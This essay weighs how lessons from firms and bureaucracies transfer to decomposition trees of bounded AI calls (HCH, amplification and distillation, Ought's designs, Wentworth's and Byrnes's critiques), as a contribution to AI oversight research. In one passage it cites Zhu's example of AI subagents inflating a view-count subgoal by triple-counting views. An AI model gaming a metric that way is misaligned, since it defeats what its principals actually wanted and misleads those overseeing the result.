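# Human Organizations and Trees of Bounded AI Calls: Which Lessons Transfer

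## How a tree of model calls works and how it differs from a firm

A decomposition tree is a structure for answering a question that is too big for any one member. The member who holds the question splits it into subtasks, those who receive the subtasks may split them again, and each level combines the answers it gets from below. Companies, laboratories and government departments divide their work in a similar way. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers have proposed building such trees out of AI models, because they might let people supervise work that no single person can judge, such as the design of a city's transit system. Supporters cite human organizations as proof that divided work can succeed, while critics cite them as proof that it fails.

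The tree is made up of calls. A call is one short run of a model that handles a single subtask and then ends. It has a bounded context, meaning a fixed limit on how much it can read and write. It is also stateless, so nothing remains afterward except what it wrote in its answer or in a shared store. A worker in a firm, by contrast, remembers today's events when she returns tomorrow. Factored cognition is the research program that studies whether hard thinking can still be done through many small, mostly self-contained subtasks.

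### HCH, the ideal tree

The purest form of the idea is a thought experiment in *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first published in January 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it with access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

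In symbols, let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he may put questions of his own to a machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) for every question Q.

A finite version starts from Hugh alone, HCH₀, and adds one level at a time: HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁).

Vaniver, a commenter under Christiano's post, pointed out that the infinite tower of copies never does any work if Hugh passes each question on unchanged. It works if Hugh answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for each one separately; the copy that gets the first lemma may ask for three smaller ones. Messages travel only up and down the tree, mostly when a copy starts and when it finishes, so Vaniver expected copies in separate branches to prove the same useful lemma thousands of times. Christiano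 conceded to another commenter that if the chain of questions never ends, more than one machine fits the definition, and some of those machines might be bad.

Every Hugh in the tree has the full knowledge and abilities of an educated adult. The copies all have the same memories from before they were copied, but none of them knows what the others are currently doing or thinking.

Strong HCH relaxes that isolation. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, described plain HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. In strong HCH, these people can also talk to each other directly and read and write a shared external memory. Zhu considered whether copies of someone who knows no calculus could design a rocket. He thought the plain tree would struggle, while in the strong version the shared memory could hold what the copies had learned so far. Most people take "HCH" to mean the plain tree, but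 Zhu warned that Christiano had come to use it for the strong version.

### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can copy Hugh, so a practical version needs a substitute. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used copies of the model they were training. A person H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion, which the model X answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H writes the final answer A. In this step, called amplification, H coordinates many copies of X to form a system that is more capable than X alone. In the next step, called distillation, X learns to produce A directly from Q. The improved X then becomes the assistant for the next round.

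The loop can start with an untrained model X that answers at random. At first the person, H, ignores X and answers easy questions unaided. X learns to copy those answers, which lets H answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into easy ones. X then learns the harder answers too. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives a more everyday example, a personal assistant. One copy of the model looks for a time for the client's team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, a third balances the budget, and the human overseer combines the results. The next model learns to produce the combined result directly.

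Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model received a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item ends up after k applications. The puzzle can be decomposed using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), so a question about sixteen steps becomes a question about eight steps, followed by another about eight more from there. The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the source of the decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the puzzles all had a known way to split them. The three researchers said this left open whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

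The word "tree" can refer to either a system that runs every time someone asks a question or a structure used only during training to produce a single model. How much of the tree's method that model retains is a separate question.

Ought (2018), a non-profit that studied factored cognition with human participants, wanted each call to take a person only about 15 minutes, so that no unrecorded state could build up and a model could learn every step from the written record. It also hoped that any bad outcome would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

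### Ought's ladder of designs

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* lists designs, starting with one person answering one question and adding equipment step by step. Throughout, H is a person with 15 minutes, x is the task, and n is the number of calls the system may make.

The simplest design is the one-shot answer, f(x, n) = H(x). It is like a snap judgment and can solve only what H can solve in 15 minutes.

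Iteration adds notes. Each person sees the task, the number of turns left and the previous person's partial answer. With three turns the formula is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))),

where the innermost H goes first, with a blank sheet and two turns still to come. The faculty here is memory, in the form of a diary. Ordinary work has a near equivalent in the handover at the end of a hospital shift, and the weakness is the same: only what one person has time to write and the next has time to read gets through.

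Recursion works like delegation. When H is asked for 351 × 5019, H can ask separate people for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the results to get 1,761,669. Every call receives a share of the total budget and returns what it does not use. With no limit on n, the design is HCH. In the thought experiment answers arrive instantly, but real people have to wait for them, so Ought had to decide what the asker does meanwhile. Its preferred solution was to stop the clock and have a different person continue from the workspace when the answer arrives. The asker's reasons are therefore lost unless someone has written them down, whereas a manager who delegates remembers why she asked.

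A list of a million numbers is still too long to fit in a question, so the system uses pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data, and a call can open it or pass it on unopened. People do the same when they refer to "the Henderson file" without having read it. The data behind a pointer never changes; a call can only make a new version. A call therefore cannot disturb anything elsewhere in the tree, and only has to be useful to whoever asked. With recursion and pointers, the system can run any algorithm. Ought argued that if it still fails at a problem, the reason is that no combination of short calls came up with the right algorithm.

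In plain recursion, a parent that gets an unclear answer has to start again with a fresh call. Follow-up messages let it continue the conversation instead. A parent that sends a message to copy @1 receives a reply and a new address, @2, for the same copy with the exchange now in its memory. The original @1 remains available unchanged, so the parent can send the same copy two different follow-ups from the same starting point, which is impossible with a human colleague. Ought took this device from strong HCH. In trials with people, Ought has to simulate it by giving each message to a new person, who reads the record of the exchange so far.

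In all these designs an answer is final once a call has sent it, and a bad split near the top can spoil the whole result. Persistent workspaces let later calls revise answers. Every workspace stays open, and from time to time a call sees it and either makes one small improvement or passes. When an answer changes, the system marks the parent's workspace as stale, and another call has to review it. Since no call sees more than one workspace, none can judge where effort is most needed, so an algorithm outside the tree decides this, as a manager would in a firm.

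The last relevant addition is inspection of the whole tree, which Ought calls reflection. A command turns the entire record of questions and answers into data that further calls can examine through pointers, much as a person steps back from a problem or a firm runs an internal audit. Ought worried that every call might act sensibly on what it sees while the tree as a whole goes wrong, because no call sees the whole. But the inspecting calls have small windows too, so a tree that can't yet reason well by splitting up a problem may also be unable to find out why by splitting up the inspection.

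### Size limits

If each call splits its question into b subquestions and the tree goes d levels below the top, the bottom level has bᵈ calls, or leaves. A commenter asked Christiano what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had a day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. Counting the top as one of the ten levels, that makes a billion people at the bottom and about 1.1 billion days of thought in total, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree was "in the ballpark" of being able to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if it had pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

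Width has a tighter limit. Models read text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. If a call can read C tokens, its own question and instructions take up q of them, and each answer from below is a tokens long, then the call can combine at most

b = (C − q) / a

answers, or about C/a when the question is short. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* contains realistic figures for a: a helper model may work through tens of thousands of tokens and send back a summary of, often, 1,000 to 2,000. Take C = 100,000 and a = 2,000, and a parent can combine about 50 answers. Two levels down there are 2,500 leaves. If each of them reads 50,000 tokens, the tree as a whole reads 125 million, while the call at the top sees at most 100,000, or one token for every 1,250 that the leaves went through. Halving the length of the answers doubles the number of branches and leaves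 each branch half the room to explain itself.

A larger C helps less than the formula suggests because, according to Anthropic, a model's recall gets worse as its context fills up. A call can use a pointer to forward a thousand-page report without reading it, but to evaluate the report, it must still open it or rely on a summary.

If each round of amplification doubles the tree, n rounds produce a tree of about 2ⁿ calls, which soon becomes too large to run. Distillation is meant to prevent this growth. In Ought's sketch, the tree never has more than about three members at a time, because each is a trained model that replaces the previous round's whole tree.

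Trees of this kind are now ordinary software. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for the programming tool Claude Code, describes helper calls that each work in a separate context. The parent passes down a single text prompt, so Anthropic tells developers to include any file paths, error messages or decisions the helper will need. The helper returns only a final message summarizing its work, and the rest is lost unless something else records it. A helper normally starts fresh, and the exception Anthropic mentions is a "fork", which begins from the parent's current conversation. Most helpers also load a file of standing instructions for the project, much like a staff handbook. Memory across sessions is an optional setting, and sessions that message each other are a separate feature. The default therefore sits low on Ought's ladder, and developers can move up it by adding these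 features.

### One purchase, handled twice

An invented case shows how the two arrangements differ. A hospital wants 200 new infusion pumps, devices that feed a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and has offers for two types. Pump A costs $2,400 and uses the standard tubing the hospital already stocks, at $3 a set. Pump B costs $1,900 but needs its maker's own tubing, at $5 a set. A pump uses about 100 sets a year and lasts five years. Before servicing, pump A therefore costs $3,900 over its life, and pump B costs $4,400.

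The purchasing department gives the job to a buyer who has worked there for eleven years. She remembers that the maker of pump B once took four months to deliver spare parts. She lends both pumps to the intensive care ward for a week, where a nurse tells the storekeeper that B's tubing looks just like the standard kind and that somebody will fit the wrong one at three in the morning. The storekeeper mentions this over lunch. The engineer who services the pumps asks why the hospital should buy 200 when half of the old ones only need new batteries. The head of department wants to spend the money before the financial year ends, and the buyer rather likes the salesman for pump A. She reads about forty of the 600 incident reports on the two models. After nine weeks the hospital orders 100 of pump A. On her next purchase she will ask about tubing on the first day.

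Now the bare tree, with recursion and pointers and nothing else. The top call receives the question, "Which of these two pumps should we buy 200 of?", with pointers to the two offers, the stock list and the incident reports. It splits the question much as Christiano and colleagues split a comparison of two transit designs:

- Which pump serves the wards better?
- Which pump costs less over five years?
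- What could go wrong with each?

The cost call splits its question into purchase price, tubing, servicing and training. One leaf looks up the tubing price in the offer for pump B and returns "$5 a set". The call on risks divides the 600 incident reports among thirty leaves, twenty to each, with identical instructions, and combines their short answers. All this takes minutes, after which the top call reads three summaries and recommends pump A.

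The leaf that looked up the price of the tubing also read that pump B accepts no other kind, but it returned only the price because it was asked only about price. The call on risks never received that fact, so no answer included the danger of a mix-up. The danger would have appeared if a call higher up had asked about it, or if the leaves had shared a store of findings. No call questioned the figure of 200. The tree did read all 600 incident reports more evenly than the department did. When the hospital buys beds the following month, the tree will start from the same point as before.

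The rival views of the comparison depend on the differences in the table below. The last column shows which view each difference seems at first to favor. Correlated errors, in the bottom row, are mistakes that different calls tend to make on the same questions, so agreement among calls is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

| Difference | Purchasing department | Bare tree of calls | Seems to favor |
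|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Workers recall earlier purchases and suppliers | A call keeps nothing after it answers | Department |
| Shared background | Workers know local habits that nobody has written down | All calls have the same broad training, but know the hospital only through the question and the pointers | Department on local matters, tree on general knowledge |
| Objection | A worker can dispute the question or take it to a superior | A call can say that the question is wrong only in its answer, if its training or instructions lead it to | Department |
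| Lateral talk | Workers talk across departments | Messages pass only through a common parent | Department |
| Learning | Workers improve with each purchase, slowly and one at a time | Calls learn nothing from one another's work; retraining changes every copy at once | Department between purchases, tree after retraining |
| Aims | Careers, budgets and friendships pull in different directions | Every call has the same training to answer the subtask it gets | Tree |
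| Cost of copying | Months to hire and train another buyer | Seconds and a small fee | Tree |
| Variety of members | Nurse, engineer and storekeeper notice different things | Copies of one model are prone to correlated errors | Department |

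## The view that successful institutions show decomposition can work

An aircraft maker can design an aircraft that no single employee fully understands. Supporters of decomposition take cases like this as evidence that people who each understand part of a problem can together solve what none of them could solve alone, and that model calls might do the same. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu went further and described how a tree could reproduce the thinking inside a company. By his account, even plain HCH, in which copies can only split questions and answer them, could do as much intellectual work as the US economy.

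His argument runs as follows, with the last two steps left implicit:

1. A person with a short turn can make some progress on a question, write it down and hand it to a fresh copy, who makes more.
2. A long enough chain of turns therefore does what one person would do by thinking for a long time.
3. A team is several people who think for a long time and exchange messages, so a tree can imitate a team by imitating each member.
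4. The intellectual work of a corporation is the work of teams of teams of teams, and that of an economy is the work of many corporations. A tree can imitate these too.
5. Corporations and economies solve problems far beyond any one person.
6. A tree of short turns can therefore solve such problems.

The argument can be useful even if it isn't literally true. If a large team of non-experts could match one expert, that would be enough to supervise an AI that designs transit systems.

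### Imitating one person with notes

Steps 1 and 2 are possible in principle but expensive. Suppose each turn lasts ten minutes and people read 250 words a minute. Someone who spends the whole turn reading gets through 2,500 words, so a turn can inherit at most that much from the turns before it. Notes of 2,000 words take eight minutes to read and leave two for thinking and writing. In general, n words of notes leave

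w = T − n/r

minutes of work in a turn of T minutes, at a reading speed of r words a minute. With 2,000 words of notes, an hour of actual work takes 30 turns, or five hours. The 15-minute turns that Ought preferred raise the ceiling to 3,750 words, and the same notes then leave seven minutes. But 2,000 words is only about four pages, and an engineer halfway through a design remembers far more than that, including the ideas she tried and dropped.

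Pointers make a much larger memory usable. Suppose the notes sit behind three levels of indexes, and each index has 50 entries of ten words. A person can reach any of 125,000 notes by reading 1,500 words of index, which takes six minutes and leaves four to read the note and use it. But whoever wrote the note must have filed it where later readers will look. In the pump purchase, the leaf that read about pump B's special tubing would have had to file that fact under risks, although its own question was about price.

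Models read much faster than people, so their limit is the size of the context. If notes take up 80,000 tokens of a 100,000-token context, a fifth is left for everything else, as in the human case. But developers can enlarge the context, while nobody can make people read ten times faster.

Errors also build up along the chain. A year of eight-hour days contains 17,520 ten-minute turns. If each handover has one chance in a thousand of losing something essential, and nobody repairs the damage, the chance of getting through the year intact is about one in 40 million. Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (Nguyen, 2020) explains this as having several copies do the same subtask and check each other's solutions. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, the risk per turn falls to about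 three in a million, and the chance of getting through the year intact rises to 95 percent. This takes three times as much work. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, and two good sets of notes rarely match. Researchers have since run relays of this kind with human participants, and their results are a better guide than arithmetic to how much gets lost.

### From one person to a company

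In a plain tree, team members cannot talk to each other directly. The parent can still reproduce a meeting by asking one copy, in the role of the engineer, for the next remark and forwarding it to another copy in the role of the accountant. If the meeting has 60 remarks, and each comes from a new person who must first read 2,000 words of notes, the reading alone takes eight hours.

Every member of HCH is a copy of Hugh, so the copies also have to imitate people with other skills, such as a hospital's nurses, engineers and storekeepers. To imitate the engineer, Hugh must first learn engineering, one set of notes at a time. Zhu partly addressed this difficulty by adding that the boxes in the tree should hold a trained assistant rather than a human. Current models already know a good deal of engineering, although they have never worked in the particular hospital being imitated.

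There is a larger gap between what a tree can express and what its members would think of doing. If Hugh were given the purchasing department's complete organization chart and procedures, he could have the tree follow them. But he receives only a question about pumps, so he has to work out for himself that the tree needs a nurse's opinion and that someone should ask whether 200 is the right number. The underlying assumption, as Nguyen put it, is that some way of dividing tasks exists that would let HCH solve any relevant task. This could be true even if no member ever found that way of dividing them.

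Zhu himself asked how an AI would learn to split tasks, and where to find people other than Christiano who could do it. He answered that Ought was collecting examples. He also suggested approaching hard mathematics by listing possible angles of attack, then trying each one as a new problem. Finding the angles can be split again, into looking at features of the problem and checking whether anything similar has a known solution. This breaks up a task that looks indivisible, but one of the lowest-level calls still has to identify the right feature and recognize its importance.

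### Large insights as chains of small ones

Zhu replied to such doubts that all difficult and creative insights come from chains of smaller and easier ones. If so, a reasoner above a certain threshold could reach any insight given enough time, which is the universality claim. Zhu reported that Christiano thinks chimpanzees fall below this threshold and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it.

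Zhu illustrated the claim with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. A person with an IQ of 120 then needs

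2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

With eight-hour days, that is 35 trillion ten-minute turns, not counting time spent reading notes. The total is also very sensitive to the ratio, and using 1,000 instead of 100 gives two trillion years. More importantly, each ratio assumes that the less able person eventually succeeds, which is the point in dispute. Zhu supported the 2,000-year figure by saying that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics, but those people had teachers, libraries and careers lasting decades.

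The history of the actual proof is a harder test. In 1993 Andrew Wiles presented a proof in which a reviewer found a gap. As Anthropic retells it, Wiles spent a year on the gap, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded earlier would repair it. The last step may have been small once both approaches were in view, which fits the idea of a chain of small steps, but Wiles had both in his memory. In a tree they would lie in separate branches, one of them marked as a failure, and the tree would have to assign a call to compare them. A thousand stored ideas form 499,500 pairs, which cheap model calls could work through, but if the insight needs three ideas together, there are about 166 million combinations.

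In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) described a task meant to be impossible for a tree. The tree's members live for one day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. In his view, no everyday metaphor would explain it to someone without calculus. Today's models already know calculus, so the example is somewhat weaker now. The same problem would arise in any field where the necessary concepts are missing from the training data and take longer than one call to learn.

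*Towards formalizing universality*, a later post by Christiano, makes the claim more exact. Let E₁ be the expectations of the tree, E₂ those of some computer program, and E those of an onlooker. The tree's beliefs dominate the program's if, for every bounded quantity X,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ],

where Φ is any simply defined fact about E₁ and E₂. If the onlooker learns that the tree expects a bridge to carry 40 tonnes and the program expects 60, she expects 40. A tree is universal, in this sense, if it dominates every program when its size may grow with the program's complexity. Christiano presented this as an open question. He expected that complicated inputs would lead people in the tree to behave badly, so he wanted to restrict what each of them sees. But he acknowledged that a tight restriction also removes any knowledge and know-how that a person can use only when she sees a lot at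 once. An editor who would notice that chapter 19 contradicts chapter 2 cannot notice it from a single page.

### Knowledge that no member has

Zhu relied on the shared memory of strong HCH to handle knowledge that takes years to learn. He pictured the people who use it carrying out the steps of a larger thinking system, like ants in a colony, and said he was still somewhat confused about the details.

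Yudkowsky had a more hostile name for such an arrangement, "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Yudkowsky argued that if the ants do not understand what the colony is doing, their good intentions cannot control what it does. Christiano agreed that well-meaning members do not guarantee a well-meaning whole. His case for safety rested on starting from weak agents and combining them without introducing harmful optimization. The objection still makes the ant colony less appealing for oversight, where people want to be able to endorse every step.

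Shared memory has helped AI agents write a complete proof of Fermat's last theorem. Anthropic released the proof in September 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote it in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. They used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements in which agents can find what others have proved and decide what to try next. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, reported that without the platform agents also duplicated work, as Vaniver had feared for the plain tree.

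This supports Zhu's preference for the strong version of the tree, though these agents behaved more like colleagues than ants. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, which caught several false ones early. One agent gave up its planned route after another pointed out an error. Another noticed that a lemma a colleague had expected to take days depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

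People provided the main division of the problem. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and filled in the thousands of steps that human readers do not need. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem, wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the result faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to the mathematics. Anthropic likewise contrasts the run with recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which did produce new mathematics. The run is therefore good evidence that many agents can carry out and refine a division of work, but weak evidence that they can discover one. Lean also gave the agents an exact test of every finished piece, and critics mainly doubt that most problems break into pieces with such clean interfaces.

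### What surviving companies prove

Step 5, that companies solve very hard problems, is true but is weak evidence about whether a tree can solve a new problem, because companies choose their work. A firm that cannot divide a job among its staff can decline the contract, leave the job to one gifted person or sell something else. The work that large firms do is therefore a sample biased toward tasks that divide well.

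Institutions that failed are also harder to observe than those that survived. Suppose 1,000 firms try to organize a new kind of work and 30 are still in business twenty years later. A visitor who tours the 30 sees sensible departments and good products. These firms prove that there is a workable way to divide the work, but a tree of AI calls that receives an unfamiliar question is in the position of one of the original 1,000, which had a 3 percent chance of surviving.

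Supporters can reply that failed attempts matter less for a tree, since it can try 1,000 ways of dividing a task in an afternoon and keep the best. That works if there is a way to identify which attempt succeeded. Customers and creditors do this for firms, roughly and slowly, and the proof checker Lean did it for the Fermat proof. But trees for oversight are meant for questions whose answers nobody can judge directly, so choosing the best attempt may be as hard as answering the original question.

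Even the institutions that survive are built from different parts than a tree of bounded AI calls. Every position in a company belongs to a person who stays for months or years and usually knows what the company is for. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano "could do nice things". He objected to Christiano's training plan, which let each simulated person work for only a day because month-long examples would be too scarce to learn from. In Zhu's example of how the purpose can get lost, one group of agents is asked to raise YouTube's revenue and sets the subgoal of raising views, which another group achieves by counting every view three times. Employees manipulate targets too, but an employee who knows that the company needs revenue can at least see that the extra views are worthless.

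Christiano's own claims were more cautious than the economy argument. He hoped that, if all went well, a tree would be like a human thinking for a long time, but he said that nobody knows whether all will go well. When he introduced HCH, he wrote that he did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as the models inside them. He guessed that a version trained to earn a person's approval probably would be, and that one trained to predict the person's answers probably would not. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he said that they disagreed partly about how far intellectual work can be decomposed, and proposed settling this by running experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed.

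## The view that bureaucracies show it will fail

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a 2022 post that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing problems. He called the post an uncharitable rant and warned that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He had argued more soberly in an earlier discussion of HCH.

Many defenders of HCH blame the failures of bureaucracies on self-interested officials. Wentworth replied that most officials are decent people trying to help. He had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone schemed for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought that organizations such as government intelligence agencies, which exist to inform the person at the top as HCH does, worked no better than the rest. If he is right, much of the trouble would remain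 even if every member had the same aims, but other researchers dispute this.

### Interfaces as a scarce resource

Wentworth's own explanation is that good interfaces are rare. In a tree, an interface is the question that goes down and the form of the answer that comes back. In a 2020 post, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he used the word more broadly for anything that translates between two mismatched structures.

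His first example is a refrigerator that once belonged to the design writer Don Norman. It had a control labeled "freezer" and another labeled "refrigerator", but only one cooling unit. One control set the thermostat, and the other set how the cold air was shared between the compartments. Suppose the freezer needs 60 units of cooling and the fresh food needs 40, and that the "freezer" control sets the freezer's share while the other sets the total. A tree that trusts the labels gives each compartment to a separate call:

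| Step | Total | Freezer's share | Freezer gets (needs 60) | Fresh food gets (needs 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Freezer call adjusts | 80 | 75% | 60 | 20 |
| Fresh-food call adjusts | 160 | 75% | 120 | 40 |
| Freezer call adjusts | 160 | 37.5% | 60 | 100 |
| Fresh-food call adjusts | 64 | 37.5% | 24 | 40 |

Each call does its own job perfectly, but the refrigerator never settles. A single call that knew both needs and the mechanism would set the total to 100 and the share to 60 percent. Someone has to understand the machine before splitting the task, because the labels suggest the wrong split.

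People have the same trouble with each other. Wentworth once heard a designer ask an engineer to put an element at the top of a web page and leave everything else where it was. The engineer kept replying that this would push everything else down. After about 30 minutes it emerged that the designer's software built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's from the top down. Because they were frustrated, they at least knew something was wrong. A call given the designer's sentence as its subtask would probably have moved everything down and reported success.

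A companion post, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, describes larger failures. At a car dealership, the marketing department advertises particular cars, and the salespeople who answer the phone don't know which ones. Wentworth says that during the US invasion of Grenada in the 1980s, army and marine radios were incompatible, so an officer who wanted to reach the other service had to call through Fort Bragg in North Carolina from a pay phone. A tree would avoid the radio problem because all its calls read and write the same kind of text. It would still have the dealership's problem, because a call that writes advertisements and a call that answers customers share only what their parent passes on.

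Wentworth's economic evidence is that lawyers, accountants, lobbyists and programmers earn a lot by translating between what people want and some complicated system. This is weaker evidence about models than about people, because a lawyer's fee has to repay years of study, while a model that has learned contract law can use it in a million calls at little extra cost. These professions also mostly deal with systems that somebody already understands. Wentworth's stronger claim is that people struggle to find a good way of dividing a problem that nobody has divided before, and easy access to legal knowledge doesn't solve that.

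Wentworth applied the idea to experiments that Cotra had proposed, called "sandwiching". A person who lacks some expertise works with a model that has it, and together they try to do as well as a human expert. He thought the results could already be seen in business. A business owner who doesn't know the law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants from a contract. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two could together. He had not seen this case himself, but he had seen product designers who could also program do far better than a designer and an engineer working together.

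One commenter replied that the trouble in these cases comes from how little information can pass between two people. A model could read all the owner's correspondence and question her for as long as she liked, without charging by the hour. That would help the call that talks to her, but the calls below it would still depend on what it wrote down for them.

### Problems that do divide well

Wentworth agreed that many problems divide well, such as those handled by assembly lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods. His example of a clean interface is gasoline, because a buyer need only state the grade, quantity, time and place. He was much more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. He objected to relying on decomposition as the main way to make AI safe, because it requires people to split every subproblem, and a single one they can't split is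 enough to ruin the result.

If a project has 500 subproblems and people can split each with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance that they can split all of them is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent.

But the calculation assumes that the project needs all 500. Engineers often choose another design to avoid a part they can't build, and a tree could do the same if it identified which part was stuck. It could also give an indivisible subproblem to one call with a larger context, if the subproblem fits in that context.

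Another commenter pointed out that startups that sell for more than $100 million nearly always have over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring more than the reverse, and that Instagram had, as he recalled, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also said that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job. The relevant comparison for a tree is a group that has to succeed without anyone doing a large part of the work.

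A third participant, drawing mostly on experience with programming projects, suggested that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people do the work of ten. By that rule, the billion people at the bottom of Christiano's ten-level tree would do the work of about 32,000. The participant called the rule a "crackpot" model and had seen only teams of up to about 100, so applying it to a billion people is a long extrapolation. Still, it illustrates how a large organization can waste most of its effort and get much more done than a small one. Wentworth's examples are stronger evidence of waste than of the claim that a big enough tree would fail.

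### Recognizing expertise

Splitting a question helps little if the member who asked it can't tell which answer is good. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth supposed that somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years. Jeff Bezos could easily pay, but he can't distinguish that person from thousands of others who claim to know. Hiring an adviser to choose doesn't help, because a buyer who can't recognize an expert probably can't recognize a good judge of experts either. Wentworth concluded that delegating more work can't get around this limit.

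In the 2025 memo *do not hand off what you cannot pick up*, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, the small organization that runs the forum LessWrong, concluded from similar experience that staff should learn to do a task, at least slowly and clumsily, before delegating it. Otherwise they are likely to choose someone incompetent, or to set a standard so high that the person can only quit or lie. He estimated that he spent about 20 hours learning enough about kitchen renovation to choose good contractors. In a tree with 15-minute turns, that learning would be spread over 80 turns, and no single member would have all of it.

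Several readers replied that judging work takes less skill than doing it. One estimated, in the discussion of the Lightcone memo, that to hire someone at the 99th percentile of a skill, an employer needs to be at the 90th or trust someone who is. Hiring someone at the 90th percentile requires being at the 75th, and avoiding complete charlatans requires being at the 25th. If these guesses are roughly right, Wentworth's regress stops, because a person at the 75th percentile can find someone at the 90th, who can find someone at the 99th. The regress would trap only people who start near the bottom, and current models' knowledge of most established fields is above that level. It remains a serious problem for questions that have no established experts, which are the questions people most want a tree to answer.

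A defender of HCH suggested that the person at the top could send the question, without splitting it, to a whole scientific community of copies. Many teams would try different approaches and criticize one another, and HCH could spend over 99 percent of its effort on catching mistakes. Wentworth replied that the question, as written in English, already only approximates what the person wants. He said that staff in software companies often hear the whole problem from their boss and still solve the wrong one.

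Wentworth also complained that defenders of HCH answer every problem by saying the people inside it can simply do X. This implies a long list of things those people must get right, and nobody has written it down. Asking the tree to write the list doesn't solve the problem, because someone who doesn't know the right questions can't see which ones are missing. The defender agreed that such a list exists and said this was why the system includes humans. He was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team would work out what to do, and he expected a cautious tree to admit its limits more often than it gave a wrong answer. Wentworth conceded that his argument applies equally to a person thinking alone, who can't check for questions she never thought of. The argument therefore counts against trees only to the extent that dividing the work makes people miss more.

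### Ten people who all understand the design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work on engineering teams, gave a more concrete reason to expect this. He accepted that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than any of them could alone. In his experience, they do this by constantly explaining things to each other until their understandings of the project overlap heavily. He expected the project to collapse if the ten were replaced by 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

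Suppose a project has 10,000 hours of work to spend, and each member needs 80 hours to understand the whole of it. With n members,

10,000 − 80n

hours are left for the design itself. Ten people have 9,200 hours left and 100 people have 2,000. With 125 people there is nothing left, even though the total budget hasn't changed.

The overlap matters because a problem in one part often has its solution in another. Byrnes would sketch algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and work out what the users needed, although he wasn't the best person at any of these jobs. Sometimes the best answer to a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem went away once he saw that the users needed something slightly different from what the team had assumed. A call that has to find a laser meeting a given specification can't discover either kind of solution,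 just as no call in the pump purchase checked whether old pumps only needed batteries.

Models read quickly, so every call could start with the same full description of the project. Byrnes answered this kind of proposal with a dilemma. If a call receives only its narrow task, he expected the system to reach a limit. If it also receives the overall goal and selects actions to advance that goal, he doubted that this is still decomposition and didn't see how it would make the system safer. The second half seems too strong, since a call can receive the project's purpose and still have permission to do only one small thing. But a supervisor could then no longer keep the wider plan from each call. Byrnes chose to work on other approaches, though he granted that even the keenest advocates of factored cognition say only that it might work and is worth trying.

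### Agents who live for one day

In Yudkowsky's challenge, the missing understanding is calculus. His one-day agents get only as far as algebra, yet together they must invent Hessian-free optimization.

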